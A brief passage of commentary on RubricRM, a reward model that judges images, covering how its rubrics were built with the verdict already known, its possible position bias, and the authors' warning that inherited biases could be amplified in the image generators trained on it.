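Most of the gain again comes from imitation. Gemini was given the winner before it wrote each rubric, so it could choose criteria and weights to justify the verdict, even when people had reached that verdict for poor reasons.

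RubricRM's main results measure judging accuracy, not position bias or the quality of generators trained with it. Position bias would be worth checking in the editing version, since the first image was preferred in 55.7% of its training pairs. Kan and colleagues warn that the judge may inherit biases from Gemini and the human labels, and that training an image generator on its verdicts could amplify them. They recommend first auditing the judge on the intended kind of content.
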